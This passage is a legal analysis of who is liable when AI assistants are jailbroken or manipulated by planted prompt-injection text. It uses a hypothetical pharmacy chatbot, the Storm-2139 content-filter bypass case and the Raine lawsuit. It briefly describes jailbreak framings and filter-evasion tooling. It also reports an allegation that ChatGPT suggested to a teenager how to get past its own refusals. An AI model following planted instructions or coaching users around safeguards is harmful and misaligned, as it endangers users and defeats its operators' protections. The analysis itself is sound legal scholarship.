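If the pharmacy sold an electronic pill dispenser with a built-in assistant, and planted text made the device release a double dose, the injured customer could sue the manufacturer without proving negligence. The Act covers components, so she might also have a claim against the model provider, although the provider could argue that installing software in a machine does not by itself make the software goods. If the same assistant told her on a website to take the same dose, she would probably have to prove negligence, and that difference is hard to justify.

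The taskforce's knife comparison favours the provider in a negligence claim. The shopper's best argument would be that the provider knew of a particular weakness and neither fixed it nor warned the pharmacy.

The same model can therefore expose its provider to different claims in neighbouring countries. Suppose the pharmacy chain launches one assistant for its customers in Dublin and Manchester in 2027. Once Ireland puts the directive into its own law, an injured customer in Dublin could sue the provider without proving that it was careless, while a customer in Manchester who received the same answer would probably have to prove carelessness.

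## What the attacker is liable for

The pharmacy and the model provider can both blame the attacker, who has little basis for shifting blame to them. He caused the chatbot to give a false dose to someone who might take it, and nearly every legal system would make him pay for the injury. His liability to the pharmacy is less certain, because he manipulated its software rather than deceiving a member of its staff.

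### Claims by the victim

An American court could treat the planted dose in variant B as a battery, the tort of intentionally causing harmful contact with another person's body. The contact can be indirect, as when someone poisons a drink. The shopper would have to prove that the attacker meant somebody to take the dose, or knew that somebody almost certainly would. Consent is usually no defence for a person who lied about the danger, so the attacker probably could not rely on her choice to swallow the medicine.

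English battery traditionally requires more direct force, but a separate tort covers harm through words. In *Wilkinson v Downton* (1897), a practical joker told a woman that her husband had broken both legs, and she recovered damages for severe shock. The UK Supreme Court narrowed the tort in *Rhodes v OPO* (2015), holding that the defendant must actually intend physical harm or severe distress and that recklessness is not enough.

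Negligence is easier to prove because the shopper does not have to show what the attacker intended. The attacker created the danger, so he owed her a duty of care, and the pharmacy's failure to stop him does not excuse him.

The flatmate in variant A has a weak claim against the pharmacy but a simple one against the attacker for deceit. Even if the answer he forwarded was genuine, the attacker concealed how he had obtained it, and a half-truth meant to mislead can amount to deceit. Section 310 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* also covers knowingly false statements that are likely to lead someone into physical danger.

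The shopper can sue for deceit even though the attacker never spoke to her. In *Langridge v Levy* (1837), a dealer lied to a father about who had made a gun, which burst in his son's hand. The son recovered damages because the dealer knew the father's sons would use it. The attacker likewise intended his lie to reach the pharmacy's customers.

If the attacker gets the assistant to make a false accusation about a local doctor and then publishes it, she can sue him for defamation. He knows the accusation is false, so she could meet even the strict fault standard that American law applies to claims by public figures.

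### Whether a person can deceive a machine

Courts traditionally defined deceit as causing a person to believe something false. Under that definition, an attacker who gets an $800 voucher from software may not have deceived anyone.

German criminal law has the same difficulty, because ordinary fraud under section 263 of the Criminal Code requires a human being to make a mistake. Section 263a, added in 1986, covers computer fraud. It punishes anyone who, seeking an unlawful gain, damages someone's property by influencing the result of data processing with incorrect data or by other unauthorised means. German courts generally consider whether the same conduct would have deceived a human employee. A user who pretends to be the manager would probably meet that test, but one who only haggles would not. The pharmacy could also sue the offender for damages, because the German Civil Code allows such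 claims for breach of a statute that protects the victim.

England's Fraud Act 2006 avoids the problem by making the lie itself a crime, whether or not anyone believes it. A person commits fraud if he dishonestly makes a false representation, intending to gain money or property or to cause someone else to lose it. Section 2(5) expressly includes representations submitted to a device that responds without human involvement.

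That Act creates a crime, but the English High Court reached a similar result in a civil claim, *Renault v FleetPro* (2007). A company had ordered cars at a discount reserved for members of an airline pilots' association, for buyers who were not members. The court accepted that a person can make a fraudulent misrepresentation to a machine if the machine would have handled the transaction differently on true information. The pharmacy's experts could repeat the conversation without the lie to test whether the chatbot would have responded differently.

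Some jailbreaks contain no lie. A user might paste in a string of meaningless characters that defeats the restriction, and the British customer who flattered a chatbot into an 80% discount may have made no false statement of fact. In such cases the pharmacy needs a different claim.

### Unjust enrichment and breach of terms

Unjust enrichment lets a claimant recover a benefit that the defendant gained at the claimant's expense and has no right to keep, even if the defendant told no lie. Suppose the attacker sells the voucher for $600, and the buyer exchanges it for vitamins that the pharmacy bought for $500 and normally sells for $800. If the pharmacy sued for deceit, it could claim the $500, or more if it can show it lost a full-price sale. If it sued for unjust enrichment, an American court could instead make the attacker hand over his $600 profit, because he knew he was doing wrong.

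If the site's terms bind the attacker and prohibit manipulation, the pharmacy can also sue for breach of contract. It would not need to prove dishonesty and could claim its foreseeable losses, such as the cost of finding out what happened. Companies already bring such claims against people they cannot name. Internet Cases describes a 2026 suit in which Microsoft sued unnamed people who had passed off malware as legitimate software for breach of contract and unjust enrichment, among other claims, and obtained a preliminary injunction.

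### Unauthorised access in American law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, prohibits obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. Ohm, in *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*, notes that it imposes civil liability as well as criminal penalties. A business that sues must normally show at least $5,000 of loss, which mainly means the cost of investigating and repairing its systems. The Act is of little use to the shopper because her medical bills are not that kind of loss.

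In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. His job gave him access to the database, but not for that purpose. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them. The Court compared this test to whether a gate is up or down, but did not decide whether a contract can create a gate or only a technical barrier can.

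Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argues that a model's restrictions are such a gate, and that a user who deliberately gets past them with a prompt has gained unauthorised access. He compares this to SQL injection, which the computer-crime scholar Orin Kerr considers illegal. He also recognises that Kerr distinguishes a real barrier from a mere "speed bump", and that it is hard to say which a chatbot's restrictions are. In *Hacking Generative AI* (2025), Kilovaty proposes ways to limit prosecutions to the most harmful cases.

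*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) calls it a stretch to treat prompting a chatbot to bypass its restrictions as hacking. A chatbot that refuses to write a password-cracking tool might produce one if the user tells the chatbot that it is teaching a cybersecurity research class and asks for an example. The user has bypassed a weak restriction, but has not broken through any code or used a false password.

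This second view fits *Van Buren* better in variant A, because the attacker used a chat window open to every customer and got the assistant to write a sentence it should not have written. Kilovaty's argument is much stronger if the attacker extracts another customer's prescriptions, because the pharmacy never opened those records to him. No court was known to have decided either point by early December 2026.

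Planted text is harder to fit into the Act. In the student article *Ignore Prior Instructions*, Khanna points out that the attacker writes only in his own content, which the assistant has permission to read, so nobody accesses anything off-limits to them. The attacker in variant B also doesn't obtain any information. Another part of the Act prohibits knowingly transmitting "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damaging a computer. Khanna questions whether ordinary language qualifies. It probably does, since the list includes "information", but the pharmacy would still have to show that a false answer counts as damage to its data or system.

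#### The Ninth Circuit on AI agents

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, decided on 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit considered who accesses a website when an AI agent uses it on a person's behalf. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop on Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Amazon sent a cease-and-desist letter and tried to block the assistant, then won an injunction in the trial court.

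The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The judges concluded that the user accessed Amazon's computers with the assistant's help. The assistant could not be the one accessing them because the Act applies to persons, and the opinion calls the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026).

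The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve ambiguities in criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. It worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminally liable. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)).

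The ruling is narrow. The JOLT Digest notes that access and lack of authorisation are separate elements, and that the court decided only the first. The court therefore did not consider whether a jailbreak exceeds a user's authorisation. It also left tort claims open. McCarthy's post quotes a footnote that preserves Amazon's right to control access through its terms of service.

Under this reasoning, a person who jailbreaks the pharmacy's assistant cannot argue that the assistant, rather than he, gained access. An attacker who plants text has a better argument, because he could compare himself to Perplexity, which also supplied instructions for software that someone else was using. The pharmacy would compare him to Robert Morris, whose self-spreading program disabled parts of the early internet in 1988. Morris was guilty under the Act even though it was his program that entered the computers.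 Techdirt distinguishes the two cases because Morris acted alone, while Perplexity's users told its assistant what to do. The shopper only asked about cough medicine, so the attacker is closer to Morris.

### The UK Computer Misuse Act

Liability under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 depends on consent, and a prosecutor does not have to identify a barrier that the attacker got past. Under section 1, a person commits an offence if he makes a computer perform any function in order to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. An attacker who gets around the chatbot's limit on discounts knows that the pharmacy did not agree to this. He could still argue that he accessed only a chatbot he had permission to use.

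Section 3 fits planted text better. It covers unauthorised acts by someone who intends to impair a program's operation or the reliability of data, or who is reckless about doing so. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager sent about five million emails to his former employer's server. The High Court held that accepting email does not mean a business consents to messages meant to disrupt its system. By the same reasoning, a pharmacy that invites reviews does not consent to one written to hijack its assistant.

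The Act gives victims no right to sue, although a criminal court can order an offender to pay compensation.

### Microsoft's action against Storm-2139

Microsoft offers OpenAI's models to business customers through its Azure cloud service. In July 2024 it discovered that strangers were using customers' API keys, the secret codes that identify paying customers, to make prohibited images. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that a group stole the keys and wrote a program, de3u, that let people with little technical skill use them. The program also detected which prompts the content filter had rejected, which helped the group find ways around the filter. Microsoft says the group made thousands of harmful images, including fake sexual images of celebrities.

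Microsoft sued ten unnamed defendants in Virginia in December 2024. The court issued a restraining order and then an injunction, which allowed the company to seize a website central to the operation. The court also let Microsoft gather evidence early, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*. In February 2025, Microsoft named four people, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and announced that it was preparing criminal referrals (*Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, 2025).

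Microsoft's complaint offers little support for treating a jailbreak that uses only words as hacking. Its CFAA claim relies on the stolen keys, because only licensed customers could use the service. Microsoft challenges the evasion of its filters mainly under copyright law, arguing that the filtering software is a protected work and that the defendants bypassed the measures controlling access to it. The pharmacy's attacker, by contrast, stole no key and used a public chatbot.

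Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* reports that the suit led to a court-ordered seizure of domains, which cut off the group's revenue. No damages award was known by early December 2026. The celebrities in the images were not plaintiffs, so the suit brought them no compensation.

### Malice, pranks and testing

Someone who wants to injure a customer, a teenager who wants a funny screenshot, and a researcher looking for security flaws could each plant the same dose. The shopper would have different claims in each case, even though her injury is the same.

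She can plead battery against the malicious attacker and seek punitive damages, which American courts award to punish especially bad conduct. The teenager is liable in negligence even though he was joking. He may also be liable in deceit if he wanted customers to believe the dose, even though he expected nobody to be hurt. If he chose a dose so absurd that he expected everyone to laugh at it, he probably lacked the intention that deceit requires.

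A researcher who has the pharmacy's permission and stays within it does not gain unauthorised access. Under a 2022 US Justice Department policy, federal prosecutors should not bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research done without permission, but the researcher can still be sued. The researcher must also protect customers during the test. If he plants a dangerous dose on a live page and leaves it there all weekend, a customer who takes that dose has a good negligence claim against him.

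The wording of a prompt can help prove intent. Kilovaty gives the example of a string of letters and symbols designed to defeat a model's restrictions, which an ordinary customer would not type by accident. Such a string proves that the user meant to get past the restrictions, but not that he meant to hurt anyone. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, proposes criminal offences for knowingly bypassing an AI system's safeguards. Under such a law, intent to get past the restrictions could be enough. The worried parent who rewords a question about a child's dose might then need an exception.

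Intent can also change the division of damages, since American states disagree on whether to compare a deliberate wrongdoer's fault with a careless company's.

### Why the attacker often does not pay

A claimant must first find the attacker. He may have posted the review under a false name, and the pharmacy's logs may contain only an IP address. American courts allow suits against unnamed defendants, whose internet providers may then have to identify them, but few businesses would pay for that over an $800 voucher.

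An attacker abroad is even harder to reach. Microsoft argued that it could sue in Virginia partly because one of the group's web addresses ended in ".org" and the organisation that manages those addresses is based there. Even if a claimant wins, a court in the attacker's own country usually has to enforce the judgment, and an Iranian court is unlikely to do that for an American claimant.

Many attackers could not pay what they owe. In April 2026 Spotify and several music companies won a $322 million judgment against Anna's Archive, a website that never appeared in court, but Bloomberg Law's *Spotify, Publishers Win $322 Million From Illicit Liberian Site* (2026) reports that they are unlikely to receive the money. An individual who owes the shopper $1,000,000 may own almost nothing. American bankruptcy law generally does not cancel debts for wilful and malicious injury, so the shopper could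 pursue him for years, but she might still collect very little.

Insurance often pays judgments that careless people could not pay themselves, but it seldom covers deliberate harm. American home insurance commonly covers injuries the policyholder carelessly causes to others and excludes injuries he expected or intended. California law also bars insurers from covering a policyholder's wilful acts.

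The shopper may therefore collect more by proving negligence than by proving battery. Suppose the teenager's family has a home insurance policy that covers him for up to $300,000. The insurer may have to pay that amount if she proves negligence, but it will probably pay nothing if she proves battery, so her lawyer might leave battery out of the complaint. She would still be $700,000 short, and whether she could collect the rest from the pharmacy would depend on how the state divides damages among wrongdoers.

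## Terms of service, indemnities and insurance

If the pharmacy has to pay the injured shopper, it will look for someone to reimburse it. The attacker probably can't pay, which leaves the model provider and the pharmacy's own insurer. The provider's standard contract is likely to leave the whole loss with the pharmacy, and since January 2026 an American liability policy may also leave it there.

### What providers require of deployers

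Small businesses usually accept a model provider's standard terms with a click, while a large pharmacy chain might negotiate its own. The standard terms change often. OpenAI replaced its May 2025 Services Agreement with a version that took effect on 1 January 2026. The newer version has the same kind of liability cap and intellectual property indemnity, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, an automated summary of the contract. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* were online in November 2026, and ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* gives 17 June 2025 as their effective date. Google Cloud (2025) published terms on 13 October 2025 and revised them a year later.

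Under all three contracts, the deployer is responsible to the provider for what its customers do with the assistant. OpenAI's 2025 agreement makes the deployer responsible for everyone who uses its application. The attacker in variant A is one of those users, so the pharmacy is responsible to the provider for his jailbreak, even though the pharmacy was his target. The contract does not make the pharmacy liable to the flatmate, who is not a party to it.

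The providers also prohibit manipulation. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban both unsolicited safety testing and circumventing its safeguards. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* dates to 12 November 2026, prohibits jailbreaking and prompt injection. It also applies to people using other companies' products built on Anthropic's model. ConductAtlas reports that Google's policy for generative AI also prohibits users from getting around built-in protections.

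These bans probably do not bind the attacker, who usually has no contract with the model provider. They matter more to the pharmacy, which agreed to its provider's policy. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, a customer may not "permit" its users to bypass safety measures. A pharmacy with reasonable safeguards could argue that it was tricked and so did not permit the bypass. If that argument failed, the attack would put the pharmacy in breach of contract.

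The rules on medical advice could cause the pharmacy more trouble. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review any recommendation about a medicine, including its dose, before it reaches someone who might rely on it. General information not applied to the individual's circumstances is exempt. Repeating the adult dose from the leaflet would probably be exempt, but telling a father how much to give his feverish three-year-old would not.

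OpenAI's policies similarly ban tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence unless a professional is involved, and OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) say its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Google bans all medical uses of its Gemini programming interface, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service*.

These rules could help the shopper even though she cannot enforce them. OpenAI's 2025 agreement expressly denies rights to third parties. But if the pharmacy promised its provider that a pharmacist would review advice about doses and then let the assistant answer alone, the promise is good evidence that it knew of the precaution. The pharmacy would also struggle to call the precaution unreasonable after agreeing to it.

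### Which way the indemnities run

An indemnity is a promise in a contract to cover another party's losses or legal costs. Each contract contains two indemnities, one from the provider to the deployer and one from the deployer to the provider, and they cover very different things.

| | OpenAI, 2025 agreement | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider covers | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
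| The deployer covers | Claims related to its application, its content or its breach of the agreement | Claims related to inputs, other data it supplied, or breaches of the usage rules | Claims over its data, its applications or breaches of the use policy |

The Google column follows the October 2026 terms as summarised in ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*. That revision also extended the deployer's indemnity to breaches involving AI agents. In a version for American government customers, available from the reseller Carahsoft, the customer's indemnity expressly includes an end user's breach of the use policy.

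None of the providers' indemnities covers a claim by a customer who took the wrong dose on a chatbot's advice. Google Cloud describes its indemnity for generated output as covering intellectual property claims, including copyright. Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment, announced in September 2023, is similarly limited. A deployer that reads only the headline "we will defend you" could easily assume that other kinds of claims are covered too.

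The deployer can lose even this protection if someone manipulates the chatbot. OpenAI does not cover infringing output if the deployer or its end users disabled, ignored or failed to use relevant safety features or restrictions. Suppose the attacker jailbreaks the pharmacy's assistant into reproducing a copyrighted medical handbook and posts the result, and the publisher sues the pharmacy. OpenAI could argue that it owes the pharmacy nothing because an end user ignored a safety restriction. Microsoft's commitment also applies only if the customer uses the product's guardrails and content filters.

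Other exclusions apply whether or not there was an attack. Anthropic excludes claims that arise from combining its model with technology it did not provide, and most customer-service assistants involve such a combination. Under the Google wording in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*, a customer loses cover if it keeps using the output after the rights holder notifies it of an infringement claim.

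### A $1,000,000 judgment under one contract

Suppose the American pharmacy built its assistant under Anthropic's standard terms and paid $60,000 in fees over the past year. The shopper in variant B sues only the pharmacy and wins $1,000,000.

The pharmacy first asks Anthropic for an indemnity. Anthropic promises to cover claims that paid use of its services, or their output, violates someone's intellectual property rights. This doesn't include claims for bodily injury, so the pharmacy gets nothing under this clause.

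The pharmacy could instead claim damages for breach of contract, but it would have to find a promise that the provider broke. The services come "as is", the provider disclaims any warranty that the output is accurate, and the pharmacy has accepted responsibility for deciding where human review is appropriate. OpenAI's 2025 agreement is slightly more useful to a deployer, because OpenAI warrants there that its services will materially match their documentation. If the documentation claimed that a model ignored instructions hidden in customer reviews, a deployer would have a specific promise to sue over.

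Even if the pharmacy's claim succeeded, the terms would cap each side's liability at the fees paid in the previous 12 months, here $60,000, and exclude indirect and consequential losses. The provider would argue that a judgment won by one of the pharmacy's customers is a consequential loss, in which case the pharmacy would recover nothing. If that argument failed, the pharmacy would still bear $940,000. The cap also applies to negligence and strict product liability, so it might limit what the pharmacy can claim for the provider's share of the fault.

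California law, which governs the contract for American customers, restricts such caps. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury. A provider that released a model with a known weakness has not necessarily injured anyone wilfully, so the ruling will seldom help a deployer.

Suppose the shopper sues the model provider instead and wins the same $1,000,000. The provider can invoke the pharmacy's promise to defend it against third-party claims "related to" inputs or other data the pharmacy supplied. The assistant sent the planted review to the model along with the shopper's question, so both count as inputs. Read literally, the clause covers nearly every claim over an answer, since every answer responds to some input. In variant A, the provider could also rely on the attacker's breach of the usage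 policy, because the pharmacy's indemnity covers breaches by its users.

The cap does not apply to indemnities, so the pharmacy could owe the full $1,000,000 plus the provider's defence costs, under a contract it paid $60,000 a year for.

| Judgment against | Claim under the contract | Most that the contract can shift |
|---|---|---|
| The pharmacy | Breach of contract by the provider | $60,000 |
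| The provider | Indemnity from the pharmacy | $1,000,000 and defence costs |

The pharmacy has two answers. The first is that the indemnity has an exception for allegations arising from the provider's own fraud, wilful misconduct, violations of law or breach of the agreement. Whether carelessness counts as a "violation of law" is debatable, and the phrase more naturally means breaking a statute or regulation. The second, better answer is that the clause does not mention the provider's carelessness, which the shopper must prove to win against the provider in negligence. In California, a general indemnity usually does not cover the protected party's own active negligence unless the wording makes that clear, although the state's Supreme Court held in *Rossmoor Sanitation v. Pylon* (1975) that the circumstances and the parties' intentions also count.

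If the indemnity does apply, the pharmacy also gets to choose the lawyers and run the provider's defence, which creates a conflict of interest. The provider's best defence may be that the pharmacy should never have connected reviews to an assistant that discusses medicines, and lawyers chosen by the pharmacy would be reluctant to argue that.

The two companies would normally arbitrate their dispute privately in San Francisco, while the shopper, who did not agree to their terms, would sue in open court. A jury might therefore find the model defective and an arbitrator later find it sound.

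### What a notice beside the chatbot can do

Many businesses display a notice saying that the chatbot's answers may be inaccurate or are not binding offers, and some have to. Anthropic requires deployers to tell their users not to rely on factual statements in the output without checking them. Its usage policy separately requires consumer chatbots to disclose that they are AI.

A notice mainly affects what a user can reasonably believe. If "Staff must confirm all discounts" appears directly above the box where a customer types, she will find it hard to argue that a voucher was final as soon as the assistant issued it. The same words at the bottom of a long page of terms would weaken her argument much less. Even the prominent notice would have little effect once the checkout had accepted the code.

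Under English consumer law, the timing of a disclaimer can matter. Under section 50 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015, what a trader tells a consumer about a service can become a term of their contract if the consumer takes it into account, subject to anything the trader said on the same occasion to qualify it. If the pharmacy's chatbot promises that a paid vaccination service includes a home visit, a notice in the chat window might qualify that promise. An email two days later would not, unless the customer agreed to the change.

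A notice can also weaken a claim for misrepresentation, much as the warnings helped OpenAI against the defamation claim in *Walters*. But a general warning is hard to reconcile with an invitation to "ask our pharmacy assistant anything". A shopper with a cough may take "answers may contain errors" to mean that the opening hours could be out of date. A specific warning, such as "Check the dose on the packet before you take any medicine", would better protect both her and the pharmacy.

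The notice can count against the business, because it proves that the business knew the chatbot could be wrong. A claimant will ask what else the business did to address that risk.

#### Injury and consumer law

In England, no notice could defeat the shopper's claim for her injury, because section 65 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015 prevents a trader from using a term or notice to exclude or restrict liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence. The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 applies the same rule to dealings between businesses. For other losses, such as the price of a wasted order, a notice to a consumer has to be fair, and one to a business has to be reasonable.

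In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990), the House of Lords held that the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 applies to a disclaimer of the duty of care as well as to a disclaimer of liability. A surveyor had carelessly valued a house for a mortgage lender, and the buyer had seen the report with its disclaimer, which the House found unreasonable. The holding would also apply to a pharmacy that argued its notice merely prevented a duty of care from arising. The decision is also useful to third parties, because the buyer was not the surveyor's client.

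American law varies more. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a release that a patient had signed on entering a charitable hospital, because the hospital provided an essential service and patients had no real power to bargain. A pharmacy advising on medicines is fairly close to that case, unlike a shop advising on curtains.

To rely on its terms, the business must first show that the customer agreed to them. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial* (2022), the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce terms behind a small, grey, underlined link that users could easily miss. It required reasonably conspicuous notice and a clear sign of agreement. The pharmacy faces the same test when it sues the attacker for breaking its terms, so it could lose both a defence and a claim if its page is badly designed.

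#### People who never saw it

The pharmacy's terms cannot bind the flatmate in variant A, who never accepted them, and the attacker could have cropped the warning out of the screenshot.

The notice can still indirectly affect an outsider who has lost only money. A clear notice might prevent the pharmacy from assuming responsibility to the voucher's buyer in variant C, as the words "without responsibility" did in *Hedley Byrne*. The duty of care for bodily injury does not depend on such an assumption, so the notice helps the pharmacy much less against the flatmate's claim.

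### OpenAI's misuse defence in *Raine*

OpenAI has relied on its terms of service in defending a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, though Adam was a ChatGPT user rather than a third party. He was 16 when he killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued in San Francisco that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and discussed methods with him.

In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied causing the death and argued that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to it. The company pointed out that its terms barred people under 18 from using the service without a parent's consent and prohibited using it for self-harm or bypassing its safety measures. It also cited a clause under which users accept that they use ChatGPT at their own risk. According to OpenAI, the chatbot had told him more than 100 times to seek help.

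The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response disturbing and said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT as the company had programmed it to act. The complaint alleges that the chatbot itself suggested a way past its refusals by telling him it could discuss suicide for a story he was writing. If a jury accepts this, OpenAI will find it hard to blame the user for getting past the refusals, as in the Tumbler Ridge suits. No ruling on the misuse defence was known by early December 2026.

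The argument combines two ideas. The first is that Adam accepted certain risks when he accepted the terms. His age makes this difficult, because California lets a minor cancel most contracts, and if the minor dies, his heirs or personal representative can cancel them for him. The second is that Adam's conduct caused the harm, which a jury could consider even if no terms existed. Even if OpenAI proved that he breached every term, it would still have to prove that a breach caused his death.

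The contractual argument fails against the shopper in variant B. She broke no rule, and she is not claiming on behalf of the attacker, as an heir claims over the death of a relative. OpenAI has a stronger position against Adam's parents than the pharmacy would have against her, because in a California wrongful-death case the dead person's own negligence can reduce what the family recovers, whereas the attacker's negligence is not attributed to the shopper. The pharmacy and the model provider can still argue that the attacker caused her injury, but his breach of their terms adds little to that ordinary argument about intervening acts and shares of fault.

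The terms may help the injured third party more than the companies that wrote them. A company that bans jailbreaking and prompt injection by name can hardly claim that it did not foresee them. Anthropic also prohibits its users from planting content that misrepresents its origin in sources that AI systems draw on, which is close to what the attacker did with his review.

The companies would answer that the ban was itself a precaution. It has some value as one if they enforce it. Both OpenAI and Anthropic say they monitor for violations, and evidence that a provider had detected similar attacks and suspended the attackers' accounts would help its defence. But an unenforced ban stops very few people who intend to break it, and it may not change what the model does. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) reported that after OpenAI reworded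 its policy on legal and medical advice in October 2025, ChatGPT would still draft a contract for anyone who asked.

### Insurance

An American shop normally relies on general liability insurance when it injures a customer. The policy covers bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. It also pays for lawyers, whom the shop needs even when the claim fails.

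Many insurers base these policies on standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 the office introduced three exclusions for generative AI that insurers can choose to add to a policy. Its definition of generative AI is broad enough to include any chatbot that runs on a language model.

| Form | What it removes when the harm arises out of generative AI |
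|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under separate products liability cover |

If the pharmacy's policy includes form CG 40 47, it has no cover for the shopper's injury. If the policy includes CG 40 48 instead, the pharmacy is covered for her injury, but not for a false claim by the assistant that a local doctor has lost her licence. The pharmacy could argue that the shopper's injury arose from the attacker's review rather than from generative AI. That argument will probably fail, because most American courts read "arising out of" very broadly in insurance policies, and the dose reached her in a chatbot's answer.

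These policies commonly cover injuries that happen while the policy is in force, even if the victim sues later. If the pharmacy's policy from July 2025 to July 2026 has no exclusion but the renewed policy contains CG 40 47, the pharmacy is covered for a shopper hurt in May 2026 but not for one hurt in August 2026.

Some insurers have drafted exclusions broader than those in the standard forms. W. R. Berkley wrote what it calls an absolute AI exclusion for policies that protect directors, professionals and the managers of benefit plans. It applies to any actual or alleged use of AI, and lists promises made by a chatbot or virtual customer-service agent among its examples. A policy with that exclusion would not cover a dispute like *Moffatt*.

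#### The cover sold instead

Other insurers now sell cover specifically for AI, but a buyer has to check what triggers payment. In May 2025 the *Financial Times* reported on a policy that the Canadian company Armilla had developed with insurers at Lloyd's of London. It pays for claims against a business whose AI tool performs worse than expected. The company's example was a chatbot that gave correct information 95% of the time at first and only 85% later. A planted review could cause one disastrous answer about cough medicine while the chatbot's overall accuracy stays at 95%. If a policy pays only when overall accuracy falls, the pharmacy might have no claim for that answer.

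Cyber insurance is better suited to attacks. In March 2024, the cyber insurer Coalition introduced an endorsement that counts AI-caused failures as security failures under its policy. This could help if the attacker extracts other customers' prescriptions. But cyber policies commonly exclude bodily injury, so they may not cover the shopper's claim.

The pharmacy may also have professional liability insurance for its pharmacists' mistakes. Coverage for the assistant depends on whether its advice counts as a professional service, and an insurer could argue that no professional was involved. A pharmacy could hold three policies and still be uninsured for a wrong dose, with the general policy excluding AI, the cyber policy excluding injuries and the professional policy covering only mistakes by human professionals. Most of this doesn't apply to the $800 voucher, because a shop's own lost revenue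 is neither an injury to someone else nor damage to property.

The exclusions also affect cover for the indemnity that the pharmacy gave its model provider. Standard general liability policies exclude liability that a business takes on by contract, except where the business has agreed to bear someone else's tort liability for bodily injury. Without an AI exclusion, the pharmacy's insurer might therefore have paid some or all of what the pharmacy owed the provider. CG 40 47 removes that cover too, so an independent pharmacy with $200,000 in assets could face uninsured claims from both the shopper and the provider, and be unable to pay either in full.

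## How the loss is divided among several wrongdoers

When an American jury holds several people responsible for one injury, it usually gives each of them a percentage of the fault. State law determines whether a defendant owes only its own percentage or must also cover someone else's. Suppose the shopper in variant B proves her case against everyone, and the jury puts 50% of the fault on the attacker, 30% on the pharmacy and 20% on the model provider. If the attacker has no money, she could collect $500,000 in one state and $1,000,000 in another on the same verdict.

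### How a jury sets the shares

Jurors set these percentages without a formula. Under the *Restatement (Third)*'s volume on apportionment of liability, they consider how badly each person behaved, including what he intended, and how strongly his conduct was connected to the harm. Bublick (2003), in *The End Game of Tort Reform*, notes that the drafters admitted nobody can compare deliberate and careless conduct precisely. They thought juries should compare them anyway, mainly because running two systems in one trial would be cumbersome.

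The attacker does not have to be in court to receive a share of the blame. In an Arizona case that Bublick cites, a court compared the fault of a careless bar with that of an unidentified attacker. The pharmacy can therefore blame the anonymous reviewer who planted the dose, and the shopper then has to argue that the reviewer deserves a smaller share.

The jury may also assign the shopper a share of the fault, for instance because she ignored the dose on the packet. Under the old rule of contributory negligence, a claimant who was even slightly careless recovered nothing. American law began to abandon that rule in the 1960s and 1970s, according to Open Casebook's *Defenses*, although Maryland still follows it. Most states now use comparative fault, which reduces a claimant's damages by her own percentage of the fault. If the jury assigned the shopper 10%, she could recover at most $900,000.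 Many of these states still bar a claimant from recovering anything if her share reaches 50% or 51%, depending on the state.

### Several, joint and threshold rules

The simplest case is a state that treats the attacker's fault like anyone else's. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. The pharmacy owes $300,000, the provider owes $200,000, and the shopper does not collect the attacker's $500,000.

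Under joint and several liability, she can collect the whole $1,000,000 from either the pharmacy or the provider, or part from each, as long as the total does not exceed her award. Kennedys' *The consequences of being even 1% liable* describes the usual objection, that the rule is unfair to a defendant who was barely responsible but has the money to pay. A witness told the Pennsylvania General Assembly (2011) that a defendant 1% at fault might have to pay 100% of an award. The best reply is that even this defendant helped cause the entire injury, and that the alternative is to leave the loss with a victim who was not at fault.

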